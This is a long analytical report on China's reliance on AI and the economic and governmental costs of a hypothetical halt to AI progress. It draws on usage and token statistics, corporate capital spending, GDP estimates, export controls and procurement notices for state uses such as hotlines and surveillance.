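This series counts anyone who used a generative-AI product at least once in the previous six months as a user, so a student who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day. Most users seem to be closer to the student. CNNIC's September report, as described in Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026), found that 76 per cent of users ask AI questions, 47.8 per cent use it for images and video, 37.6 per cent for text, and 32.5 per cent for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Only 10.8 per cent generated code, according to China Innovation Watch's account of the December data. People who ask a chatbot only simple questions could go back to a search engine with little loss.

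The latest figures may also be older than they appear. The shares for questions and for images that China Innovation Watch published in April, from the December data, match the September ones to the decimal point. It is more likely that CNNIC reused its earlier survey than that habits stayed the same while 100 million people joined. Wang's article also describes the 700 million figure as an estimate.

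Token counts measure activity better than user counts, because someone who works with AI all day generates far more tokens than someone who tries it once. The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, says Chinese models handled 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Zhang (2026) notes in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* that no independent data was immediately available to check these figures. They are at least consistent with the agency's total for 2025, which was about 21.1 quadrillion according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). That total averages 58 trillion a day, which is plausible for a year that began at just over 1 trillion a day (Tang, 2026, *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025*) and ended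 at 100 trillion.

The latest figure is less certain. Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* reports that in August China's state television put daily use at more than 500 trillion tokens as of June 2026, without naming the body that counted them. That would mean daily use more than tripled from March's 140 trillion in three months, after rising by about 40 per cent in the previous three. Agents could explain part of the increase, since they use tokens each time they search, reread material, call other software or retry a step. But the state broadcaster CNR (2026) reported that in November the organisers of the World Internet Conference, an annual event in Wuzhen, still quoted the March figure. That figure is safer to use until the data agency confirms the higher one.

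Even accurate token counts are a poor measure of how much people need the output. An agent that rereads a long contract twenty times uses far more tokens than a model that flags one shadow on a scan for a doctor. Electricity use is a rough check, because power companies meter and bill it. Internet data services used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours from the start of 2026 to mid-September, over 40 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Caijing's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). That is fast growth for any industry, but far smaller than the hundredfold rise in tokens during 2025. More efficient chips and models explain part of the gap, and data centres also do much work unrelated to AI. Still, a thousandfold rise in tokens plainly doesn't mean that useful work has grown as much.

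Payments would be better evidence of reliance. Liu Liehong, head of China's data agency, said in March that some model developers had earned more in 20 days than in all of 2025. Some customers valued the services enough to pay for them, but Liu did not say how many customers were Chinese or received subsidies.

### Phones and robots

The NDRC reported that more than 100 million AI phones, AI computers and similar devices shipped in 2025, and MIIT reported more than 100 million for the first half of 2026. If both used the same definition, the rate of shipments roughly doubled. The rise is weak evidence of greater use, because manufacturers are adding AI features to models that people would have bought anyway. Most people also keep a phone for several years, so the share of AI phones among those in use will lag behind their share of those on sale. CNNIC found that 38.7 per cent of internet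 users had bought smart hardware online within six months, but this is an even broader category that includes wireless earphones and fitness bands.

The robot statistics are the most reliable of all these series but have the least to do with AI. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, recorded 354,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024 and 59 per cent of the world total. Electronics factories took 96,400 of them, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. These figures do not count AI systems, because an industrial robot need not contain any AI. An arm that welds the same seam all day, for example, follows a path that an engineer programmed. The federation expects installations in China to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until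 2029, and its president said that the new five-year plan steers AI research towards physical uses such as robots. More of the robots will presumably use AI as that happens.

The robot figures do contain a clue about reliance, though. The federation attributes much of the demand to an ageing population and a shortage of workers. If a factory uses robots for jobs it couldn't fill, it has no dismissed workers to rehire for those jobs, so it can become dependent on the machines without laying anyone off.

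### What employers and workers report

Private surveys give the highest numbers. KPMG found in the autumn of 2026 that 81 per cent of the Chinese companies it surveyed had deployed AI agents in their technology or IT functions, compared with 69 per cent worldwide. In a survey of professionals by the recruitment site Zhaopin, Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and others, 97.5 per cent used AI tools at least once a week, up 19.3 percentage points from 2025, and 47.8 per cent used them daily. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) reports both surveys.

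A recruitment site mostly reaches people who work at desks or want to, and KPMG asked about the departments where AI tools are most useful. Such surveys are good at showing the direction of change among office workers, but they can't be extended to the whole economy, where about half the population hadn't used generative AI in six months. Factories are also further behind than offices. According to etnet, MIIT's stated policy in October 2026 was to develop and test industrial agents prudently and to spread each one only when it had matured, which suggests that most production lines didn't yet need them.

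Zhaopin found that 51.3 per cent of companies had vague rules, or none, on who owns the intellectual property that AI produces. A company that depended on AI for its designs or software would probably have clear rules by now, if only because its lawyers would have insisted on them.

### Four tests of reliance

Firms and people can use AI every day and still do without it if they have to. Four questions would separate that from real reliance:

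- Can anyone still do the task without the AI?
- Has the firm cut staff, or stopped replacing those who leave, because the AI does their work?
- How long would it take to return to the old way of working, and at what cost?
- Does the firm keep paying once subsidies and official encouragement end?

None of the public series answers these questions, but there is some evidence on each from particular firms.

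Production planning at Nanjing Iron and Steel is the strongest example of a task without a manual fallback. The company runs 165 AI models along its production lines, according to World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*. Customers enter the dimensions they want online and the lines produce to order. The company says that 98.5 per cent of orders now arrive on time and that it has gained more than 500 million yuan through lower costs and higher earnings. It also needs to hold only five days' worth of raw materials, which has cut the capital tied up in stock by two-thirds. With so little stock, the mill would have very little time to switch to manual planning if the AI system failed, whereas a mill with two months of ore could manage with clerks and spreadsheets, at least for a while.

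That plant is far from typical. It is one of 15 "leading" smart factories, in which AI reaches more than 70 per cent of business scenarios. Output per worker or machine in these factories rose by an average of 29 per cent, and the defect rate fell by 47 per cent. But MIIT selected them as examples for others to follow, so their results are a poor guide to the rest. At the end of 2025, MIIT counted more than 35,000 factories at the basic level, about 8,200 at the advanced level and 500 at the level below "leading". By November 2026 the total had passed 56,000, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警*, and most of the additions are probably basic too. Together, the leading plants use more than 6,000 specialised models, all of which they could keep under a halt.

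Firms may also rely on AI for office work. The NDRC's Wang said in November that agents in finance, logistics and foreign trade could complete contract reviews, customs declarations and insurance claim assessments. Whether this amounts to reliance depends on what happened to the people who used to do that work, and he didn't say. An insurer that kept its assessors to check the agents could return to the old method almost immediately, while one that let them go two years ago would have to find and train new ones.

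The best public figures on staffing come from Zhaopin and Peking University, which found that 59.7 per cent of enterprises had used "digital employees" to some extent, and 13.4 per cent had added them to the formal headcount and set performance targets for them. Including software in the headcount suggests that managers think of it as filling a post. Firms may also do it to look modern, and it doesn't show that anybody lost a job. The NDRC has promised to strengthen monitoring of the risk that AI replaces workers. Its findings would be more useful than any penetration rate if it published them by industry and occupation.

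Nobody seems to have measured how long Chinese firms would need to return to working without AI, but it would not be difficult to find out. MIIT could add a question to its survey of larger manufacturers, asking how many days of normal output a firm would lose if its AI systems stopped tonight. When a large cloud provider fails for an afternoon, researchers could also compare firms that rent their models from it with similar firms that run their own. Households could surely revert within minutes for most of the uses that CNNIC lists. A steelworks with five days of stock could need months, since it would have to rebuild its stocks and hire planners who know how to schedule by hand.

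Most of the AI+ subsidies are too recent to show whether firms will keep spending on AI when the subsidies run out, but surveys of executives give indirect evidence. Deloitte surveyed 205 executives in China, and almost half said that returns after deployment were below expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). Many could not clearly calculate the return. Accenture surveyed 200 executives a few weeks later and found that about 57 per cent of firms planned to support AI investment with new budgets, according to Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (2026). Both companies sell advice on adopting AI, and 200 executives are a small sample for an economy of China's size. Deloitte's result is somewhat more convincing because it is less favourable to AI, though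 firms disappointed with their returns may also hire consultants.

If both surveys are roughly right, many firms are spending more on AI even though it has not yet paid off. Some are probably following official encouragement or their competitors. Others may expect better models to deliver what current ones have not. Those firms would depend more on AI progress than on the AI they already have, and a halt would remove their reason to spend more.

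Abandoned pilots would be the most direct evidence, because a firm that drops an AI tool without trouble never relied on it, but nobody appears to have published a count. Ministries publish lists of benchmark projects, and companies have little reason to advertise the ones they abandoned, so the public record makes AI look more deeply embedded than it is. Zhu Keli, who heads a research institute on the new economy, told Xinhua that "AI Plus" was no longer an experiment for a few early companies. In the same article, Xinhua's reporters acknowledged that many earlier applications had never got beyond sample projects. Someone could test this cheaply by phoning the companies on the first official lists of benchmark uses two years after publication to ask whether the system is still running and who would do the work if it stopped.

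## What China's economy would lose if AI progress stopped

Many Chinese firms are paying for AI that has not yet earned back its cost, some because they expect better models soon. The companies that build data centres, design chips and train models have invested far more based on the same expectation. The economy's total loss from a halt would depend on the size of these companies' business and on how much of it could continue with existing models.

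### An industry worth about 0.8 per cent of GDP

In December 2026 Wei Wei, head of science and technology at MIIT, said that China's core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion), according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). That is equivalent to about 0.8 per cent of GDP, assuming full-year GDP of 148 trillion yuan. Global Times' *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year in the first nine months of 2026* (2026) puts GDP for those nine months at 107.11 trillion yuan. The same pace would give about 143 trillion for the full year, but the last quarter is normally the largest, so 148 trillion is a fair guess.

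The share may be somewhat higher, because the 1.2 trillion yuan seems to be the total that officials had published for 2025. CAICT, MIIT's research institute, put that year's growth at 40 per cent, according to Tang's *China's AI industry scale exceeds $167 billion in 2025, up 40%* (2026). The same growth in 2026 would bring the industry to about 1.7 trillion yuan, or 1.1 per cent of GDP. Lu Ting, chief China economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, also expects the industry to exceed 1 per cent of GDP, according to the AI-generated digest of his commentary in Caixin Global's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026).

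But the figure probably measures sales, while GDP counts only the value that each company adds. A server maker that buys parts for 60 yuan and sells the server for 100 has sales of 100 yuan but adds only 40 to GDP. Measured by value added, the core industry could be well under 1 per cent of GDP.

CAICT divides the industry into infrastructure, such as chips and data centres (38 per cent in 2025), models (7 per cent) and applications (55 per cent). Many applications could run on existing models for years, so a halt would spare much of the largest part. But infrastructure grew by 59 per cent in 2025 and models by 189 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for applications. On these figures, infrastructure and models provided about two-thirds of the industry's growth that year.

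More than 80 per cent of China's AI industry is in Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong. These are among the richest parts of the country and could absorb a loss better than most, but their leaders also have more influence over national policy than most.

### Who pays for the building

Three private companies do most of the building. According to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, spent more on capital projects in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and then nearly as much again in the next three months. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba is spending more than it earns. Feng reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised its 2026 capital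 spending budget by at least a quarter in May. The new budget was over 200 billion yuan, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. By September the company was considering more than twice that, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026).

The three state telecom operators are cutting their total spending and shifting what remains from phone networks to computing power, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*, Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) and China Daily (2026).

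| Company | Capital spending | Earlier figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 166.1 billion yuan, January to September 2026 | About 79 billion in all of 2025 | The Business Times |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan, July to September 2026 | About 32 billion in the same months of 2025 | The Straits Times |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) considered for 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan planned in May | The Straits Times, The Decoder |
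| China Mobile | 136.6 billion yuan planned for 2026, all uses | About 151 billion in 2025 | Yicai Global |
| China Telecom | 73 billion yuan planned for 2026, 35 per cent of it for compute | About 80 billion in 2025 | Caixin Global |
| China Unicom | 50 billion yuan planned for 2026, over 35 per cent of it for compute | 54.2 billion in 2025 | China Daily |

ByteDance's figures overstate what it spends in China, since its projects include a $25 billion one in Thailand.

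Government funding is small by comparison. The national AI investment fund has 60 billion yuan in total (Evelyn, *Chinese AI firms top 6,000 in 2025*, 2026), less than Tencent spent between July and September. Local governments have little to add. In the first nine months of 2026, China's public revenue rose by only 1.4 per cent and public spending fell by 3.5 per cent, according to Goldman Sachs figures in UA.News' *China's real GDP grew by 4.5% in the third quarter* (2026).

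The state's plans are much larger than its funds. In September MIIT published a five-year plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030 (Ma, *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, 2026). The total presumably includes phone and fibre networks. The ministry also wants 9,800 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of AI computing power by then, about six times the 1,590 that officials reported for 2025. Private companies would have to pay for much of that capacity, and they will do so only if they expect it to earn money.

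A team linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, puts China's AI spending in 2026 at about $220 billion, a quarter of the American total. This consists of $160 billion in capital spending and $60 billion for training and running models, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). Lu Ting puts capital spending at 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $180 billion, including power grids. The core industry happens to be the same size, but adding the two figures would count some money twice, because much of what Tencent spends on servers is also the server makers' sales.

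### Less than half a point of growth

Economists' estimates of what AI adds to Chinese growth are fairly close. Lu Ting puts it at roughly 0.3 percentage points in 2026, and the China Finance 40 Forum team at less than 0.4. Lu Zhe, in *AI如何拉动中国经济？与美国有何差异？* (2026), estimates 0.3 to 0.5 points for 2025 and 2026, including supplier industries and exports. A deputy head of the statistics bureau said that "new growth drivers" had provided over 40 per cent of growth, according to Global Times' *China's new growth drivers gain ground* (2026), but that much broader category includes all high-end manufacturing, the digital economy and modern services.

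The few tenths of a point that AI adds to China's growth matter more than they usually would, because growth of 4.6 per cent is only just within the government's 2026 target of 4.5 to 5 per cent. Without AI, growth would have been between 4.1 and 4.3 per cent, and Beijing would have been on course to miss the target.

A halt could lower growth by more than AI investment had been adding, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. A contribution of 0.3 percentage points means that companies spent about 420 billion yuan more on AI than the year before, in an economy of some 140 trillion. If they kept spending the same amount, the contribution would drop to zero. If a halt made them cut spending by 420 billion, AI would take 0.3 points off growth, leaving it 0.6 points lower than in the boom year. The actual loss would be smaller because companies import many of their most expensive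 chips, and GDP excludes imports.

Some of these losses will happen even without a halt. Shan Hui, chief China economist at Goldman Sachs, said in July that AI's contribution to growth might gradually decline, according to TechNews' *高盛：AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速* (2026). Tencent expects its capital spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and fall from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. A halt after that fall would do less damage to Tencent's construction than one in 2027. Alibaba, however, still plans to expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032.

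China also sells equipment to companies building data centres elsewhere, so a joint halt would also cut American orders for Chinese goods. AI and other technology goods made up 33 per cent of Chinese exports by August 2026, up from an average of 25 per cent over the previous decade, according to the column *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026). Net exports (exports minus imports) provided almost 40 per cent of growth in the third quarter.

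But such goods also make up 37 per cent of China's imports, because its factories assemble foreign components. If orders fell, those imports would fall too, so the column concludes that the damage to GDP could be contained. Lu Ting adds that exports of chips and servers rose by 79.1 per cent in the year to April mainly because a shortage had pushed up prices. A fall in those prices would hurt exporters' profits but take much less off real GDP, which measures volumes.

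### Why Beijing wants growth from AI

The government has few other sources of growth. Real-estate investment fell by 20.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 and total fixed investment by 7.2 per cent, according to The Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026). Retail sales in September were only 1.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. Construction output shrank by 4.1 per cent while software and information services grew by 10.4 per cent, according to etnet's *中國第三季GDP金融業GDP增幅縮窄至4.1%，房地產業跌0.4%* (2026). The workforce is also shrinking, so leaders look to AI, which could produce more with fewer people. At a State Council meeting on 16 October, they called again for a deeper AI+ programme focused on the real economy, Global Times reported.

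Lu Ting thinks AI is far too small to make up for the decline of property, which has fallen from a peak of 14.5 per cent of GDP to about 6 per cent. All of China's AI investment equals about a tenth of that fall. He also argues that AI makes weak demand worse by moving income from workers, who spend most of it, to the owners of capital, who save more. The benefits go mainly to Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, while inland regions get data centres that employ few people. He wants Beijing to write off bad property debts, give local governments reliable tax revenue and spend more on social protection.

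If he is right, China's economy would lose fairly little in a halt, because its largest problems have other causes and remedies. His figures for AI's size match everyone else's, so that part of his case is hard to dispute. His claim that AI lowers demand is more speculative, because cheaper services can also leave people with more to spend.

Leaders may still resist a halt for the sake of growth they haven't seen yet. In October People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called for more public confidence in AI after people claimed online that the country was failing to use it productively. Since property collapsed, AI has looked small next to the economy's problems, but the collapse also makes officials less willing to give AI up. A government that is only just meeting its growth target will hesitate to lose even 0.3 points.

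### Jobs

Employment gives Beijing reasons both to speed AI up and to slow it down. Officials want machines for jobs that nobody will take, but many young graduates want office work, which is what current models do best. The statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment figures in 2023 after the rate reached 21.3 per cent, and later resumed with students excluded.

Lu Ting expects entry-level office workers to lose the most from AI. Those who lose their jobs go into gig work, such as deliveries, which already has more than 200 million workers and little room for more. Self-driving vehicles and robots could take over some of that work too.

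The evidence of displacement so far is weaker than the argument. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, the same as a year earlier. But that rate would miss much of the harm Lu Ting describes, because a former clerk who now delivers meals counts as employed. Caixin Global's *Beijing's Plan to Unlock AI's Economic Potential* (2025) summarises findings by two economists at ICBC International, part of a large state bank. They found that AI had mostly replaced people outside firms' core departments, where firms laid off 5 to 20 per cent of staff. Firms more often used AI to replace work they had previously outsourced. The economists were writing in August 2025, before office agents spread widely.

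Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that employment was still rising and that China was short of 5 million workers with AI skills. He also expected wider use of AI to replace some jobs, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Officials have responded with retraining, closer monitoring and the 18 points that ask firms to warn affected workers.

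Jobs seem unlikely to decide whether Beijing accepts or rejects a halt. Beijing can protect jobs by slowing adoption without a treaty, for example by issuing fewer licences for driverless taxis. A halt would leave in place the models that already do clerks' work, so it would mainly delay the replacement of drivers and manual workers. It would also destroy few jobs directly. Construction crews and AI engineers would lose work, but finished data centres need few staff.

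### Export controls and the chip industry

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he had eased the rules for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Beijing did not immediately let Chinese companies buy it, partly to protect its own chipmakers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Many firms got around the controls by using American chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026 Washington announced rules against this practice.

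These controls limit how much China can build on AI progress. Tencent told investors that its next Hunyuan model would take longer to develop under the new rules, and its president, Martin Lau, said it could no longer supply high-end graphics chips abroad by itself. Zhang Yutong, president of the model developer Moonshot AI, said at Davos that her company had built a comparable model with 1 per cent of the resources of leading laboratories. She has an interest in saying so, and "resources" is a vague term. Still, companies that cannot get the chips cannot spend as much as their American rivals, so they have less to lose if development stops.

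But the same controls have created customers for Chinese chips. ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on domestic chips and has held talks with the Shanghai designer Iluvatar CoreX about chips for running models, according to Outlook Business' *ByteDance Secures $29.6 Bn Loan From Nearly 30 Banks For AI Expansion*. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, has announced a processor for early 2027 and filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. Tencent expects the latest rules to speed up the move to Chinese suppliers.

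This changes who would oppose a halt. If Chinese firms bought only from Nvidia, the loss of chip sales in a halt would mostly hurt the US. But the new designers have shareholders, workers and government sponsors in China, and MIIT has promised to keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips. A halt need not ruin them, because firms would still need chips to run existing models. However, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban chip research, which would hurt them more than Nvidia because they are still trying to catch up. So when the US tightens its controls, it reduces the progress China could lose in a halt but enlarges the industry most likely to lobby against one.

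### What would go at once and what would stay

Data-centre orders would probably fall first. ByteDance has held early talks with suppliers about a cluster of 5 to 6 gigawatts at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, a city with cheap renewable power and cold weather. At about 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, it could cost 800 to 960 billion yuan, more than half of what Lu Ting expects all of China to spend on AI this year. The company hopes to take over the buildings in early 2028, according to Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*, so a halt in 2027 could leave the site half built. ByteDance might still finish part of it to run its existing models, but a treaty that capped chip production would limit how much.

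Tencent paid suppliers about 86 billion yuan in advance for compute between July and September. That is the difference between its free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of minus 69.1 billion yuan and the plus 16.9 billion it would have had without those payments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). If a halt led Tencent to cancel its orders, there would be a dispute over who keeps the money.

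Banks are less exposed to a halt than the size of the loans suggests. ByteDance recently arranged to borrow $29.6 billion without collateral, and Chinese banks took on more than 60 per cent of the loan. The company could probably repay it because its large advertising business does not depend on future AI models.

Shares would fall within hours. According to the column on an AI bust, Chinese equities would suffer far more than GDP. Shares in Chinese cloud companies slid when Washington announced the November rules. Some of the optimism has already gone. cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* puts Alibaba's value at about $200 billion, less than half what it was a little over a year ago. Alibaba's shareholders might even find some comfort in a halt that stopped every rival at once, since spending on cloud infrastructure accounted for much of the company's negative free cash flow of 34.5 billion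 yuan last quarter. Investors in T-Head or in a company that only develops models would not. Chinese households keep far more of their savings in housing than in shares, so a crash would reduce their spending less than falling house prices have.

Tencent's experience of the November rules suggests that an AI supplier could keep selling its services for some time without new models. Tencent's next model will take longer, but the company does not expect its cloud revenue to suffer. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said this revenue comes mainly from WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, and from selling access to models, and that Chinese chips can run both. Cloud revenue was 35 per cent higher than a year earlier, and WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users. However, companies like to reassure investors after bad news, and these customers may be paying partly because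 they expect improvements.

Alibaba is in a similar position. Its recurring cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 67 per cent, largely because they were adopting more AI products, according to Alibaba (2026). The spread of AI applications was also creating demand for chips, servers and smart devices, according to a statistics bureau spokesman cited in Liu's *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth* (2026). Part of the infrastructure business would therefore survive as long as firms kept adopting existing models.

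The ICBC International economists expect AI's economic gains to follow an S-curve, with heavy investment and little growth at first, then faster growth as uses spread across industries. When they wrote, most industries were still at the pilot stage. If they are right, most of the gains from present models are still to come, and a halt would not prevent them.

Later, China would lose the work that future AI might have done but present models cannot, such as much of elder care and repairs in places that robots cannot yet handle. The value of that work is hard to estimate, and Lau told investors that nobody knows when even existing AI products will turn a profit. The loss would matter most in the 2030s, as the workforce shrinks further, though the draft treaty would soften it somewhat by allowing industrial automation, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

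## AI in Chinese government, policing and public services

The Chinese state also uses AI for its own work, from answering residents' questions to monitoring the streets. Police forces and city offices have no investors to satisfy, so they would resist a halt for different reasons than Tencent or Alibaba would. They could lose more from a halt if their work needs better models than the ones they already run.

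### The rush to install DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights, so any office with suitable servers could run a copy. Shenzhen had the full version on its government cloud by 10 February, for round-the-clock enquiries and data analysis, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Longgang, a Shenzhen district of 4 million people, adopted it in the same weeks, the South China Morning Post (2025) reported. The district had already launched 34 government applications on Chinese models since 2024, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work*. In Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, the Communist Party chief urged senior officials to master models such as DeepSeek, Dang (2025) reported.

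By early March 2025, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding reported in Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). Guiyang used the model in a chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can suggest first aid. Beijing offered businesses an "AI civil servant" to help them register and fill in forms. But Zhiding made its count less than two months after DeepSeek's R1 model came out, and few of these installations can have changed how an office worked by then.

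CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* names more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments have deployed. The south-eastern city of Xiamen published a list of over 100 uses of AI it would like to try, with a contact for each, presumably so that AI companies could make offers. Most involve routine work such as finding errors in paperwork or helping teachers mark assignments, but several, mainly from district governments, are for surveillance, according to CSET. Officials may never have bought most of what they listed.

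### Beijing's warning against showy projects

Even one town, Shanxin in Guangxi, installed its own copy of R1 to identify households at risk of falling back into poverty, according to Global Times' *Chinese grassroots govts apply DeepSeek to identify risks*. China Daily (2025) reported that deploying such a model costs millions of yuan, a heavy burden for some local governments.

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC tried to impose some order with their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). They suggested 13 uses, including answering enquiries, drafting documents, assisting law enforcement and predicting disasters. They also warned against "digital formalism", or technology for show, and told officials not to chase novelty, build duplicate systems, force staff to use unhelpful tools, or neglect systems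 once built. These warnings are so specific that the problems probably already existed. County governments and those below them should in principle share the models and computing power of the level above, so Shanxin would not have its own model.

The two agencies want AI to stay in a "supportive" role, with safeguards such as human review of answers to the public. If departments follow this, their staff will still be able to work without AI. However, the agencies also told departments to keep updating the underlying models and encouraged them to explore AI agents, so officials do expect to benefit from progress in AI.

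### Which uses need better models

Most of the state's current uses could continue on existing models, and some of the most intrusive rely on older technology.

| Use | What it can run on | What better models might add |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries and document drafting | Existing language models linked to current policy files | Fewer mistakes and less checking |
| Hotlines | Speech recognition and existing language models | More calls handled without an operator |
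| City management | Cameras, sensors and image recognition | Better advice on how to respond to an alert |
| Courts and casework | Legal search and existing language models | Legal reasoning that judges could trust |
| Schools | Existing models for marking, cameras for monitoring | Better individual teaching and research agents |
| Censorship | Word lists, filters and existing language models | Better detection of irony and coded language |
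| Video surveillance | Face and object recognition | Agents that connect footage with other records |

Government software can partly make up for a model's age by looking up the relevant documents each time someone asks a question and passing them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An old model can then explain a new tax rule. The October guidelines recommend this method for public enquiries.

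Courts and police have similar needs. The agencies list tools that find laws, judicial interpretations and similar past cases, then suggest how to handle the current one. China's Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide cases for them. While that rule stands, a halt would have little effect on the courts.

Schools could lose somewhat more from a halt. According to CSET, the education ministry's plan covers deciding where to build schools, monitoring teachers and students more closely in classrooms, and using agents to speed up scientific research. Existing systems can do much of the monitoring, but research agents would clearly benefit from better models. Spending on some of this is still small. Shanghai's examinations authority budgeted 1 million yuan in June 2026 for a data platform and research into an exam model, according to its negotiation documents.

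Censors have had more work since generative AI made it easy to produce convincing text and video. A halt would also stop the models that produce this material from improving, so censors could keep up more easily using the filters they already have.

Video surveillance depends least on frontier AI. The government began installing AI surveillance widely between 2017 and early 2020, and Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii went on to dominate the world market for facial recognition, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). These systems match faces against databases, which doesn't require a language model. In March 2025 Thome knew of no evidence that the authorities were using DeepSeek for surveillance, though she thought they were highly likely to do so.

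### A hotline in Shanghai

Shanghai's 12345 hotline, which takes residents' complaints and questions, is an example of AI spreading through a single public service. The city's petitions office buys the AI. According to its 2026 budget (上海市信访办公室, *上海市2026年市级部门预算*), the office also handles grievances that people bring to the government by letter or in person, and analyses this information for the city's leaders.

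The office set a ceiling of 11.29 million yuan for AI and data services on Shanghai's 12345 citizen hotline in 2025, according to 上海市政府采购中心's tender, *上海12345市民服务热线数据分析及大模型技术支撑服务项目* (2025). Bids were due on 22 September, and the contract ran only until the end of December. The requirements for 2026 are in 上海政府采购网's *上海12345市民服务热线2026年数据分析及大模型技术支撑服务项目*. AI wrote up calls as complaint tickets at 4 operators' desks in 2024 and 80 in 2025, and the large-model service is meant to cover 400 desks in 2026. The supplier has to provide 16 AI chips for training and 88 for running models, and keep at least 35 people on site.

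The software suggests answers to operators, spots duplicate complaints and helps send each one to the right department. The supplier must also write a daily report on public opinion and a quarterly report on people who call often, and improve a model that flags callers who make threats. The purchase list shows these three monitoring tasks as separate items. City leaders have told the hotline to remove risks before they grow, so the same service can get a broken street light repaired and warn officials about discontent.

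Operators could presumably go back to typing their own tickets within a day. A senior official who visited the hotline also insisted on human checks. The office has kept paying for the service, which is some evidence that the office values it. A fall in operator hiring since 2024 would be stronger evidence of dependence, but the procurement documents don't cover operator staffing.

### What procurement notices can and cannot show

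Public tenders show who is buying AI, roughly how much they will spend, what they want it for and whether they buy it again, though each of these needs some interpretation.

Putuo, another part of Shanghai, budgeted 18.99 million yuan in February 2026 for a platform to serve the whole district government. About 70 per cent of this was for servers and network equipment rather than AI software, according to Putuo's tender. The district required domestic chips. It wanted AI to draft documents, summarise policies, assist research and search files for at least 50 departments and 1,000 users, but the system needs to support only 30 users at once. The model must accept at least 30,000 tokens of input, fewer than R1 could take a year earlier, so Putuo doesn't seem to have been waiting for more capable models.

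Minhang, another Shanghai district, was seeking bids for its own large-model platform in the same fortnight, four months after Beijing warned against duplicate systems. Shanghai's districts rank above ordinary counties, so the rule on sharing may not bind them, but two separate platforms in one city look like the kind of fragmentation the agencies wanted to prevent.

Repeat purchases are better evidence of reliance than first purchases, because an office has less reason to expand a system that nobody uses. The hotline's growth from 80 desks to 400 is therefore stronger evidence than the launch of any chatbot, although an official with an adoption target might expand an idle system too. Purchases without competition are harder to interpret. In June 2026, Shanghai's medical insurance centre invited a single supplier to negotiate over a 24.09 million yuan project for its hotline. The centre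 may be unable to change supplier without disrupting the service, which would be real dependence, or officials may have preferred a familiar company.

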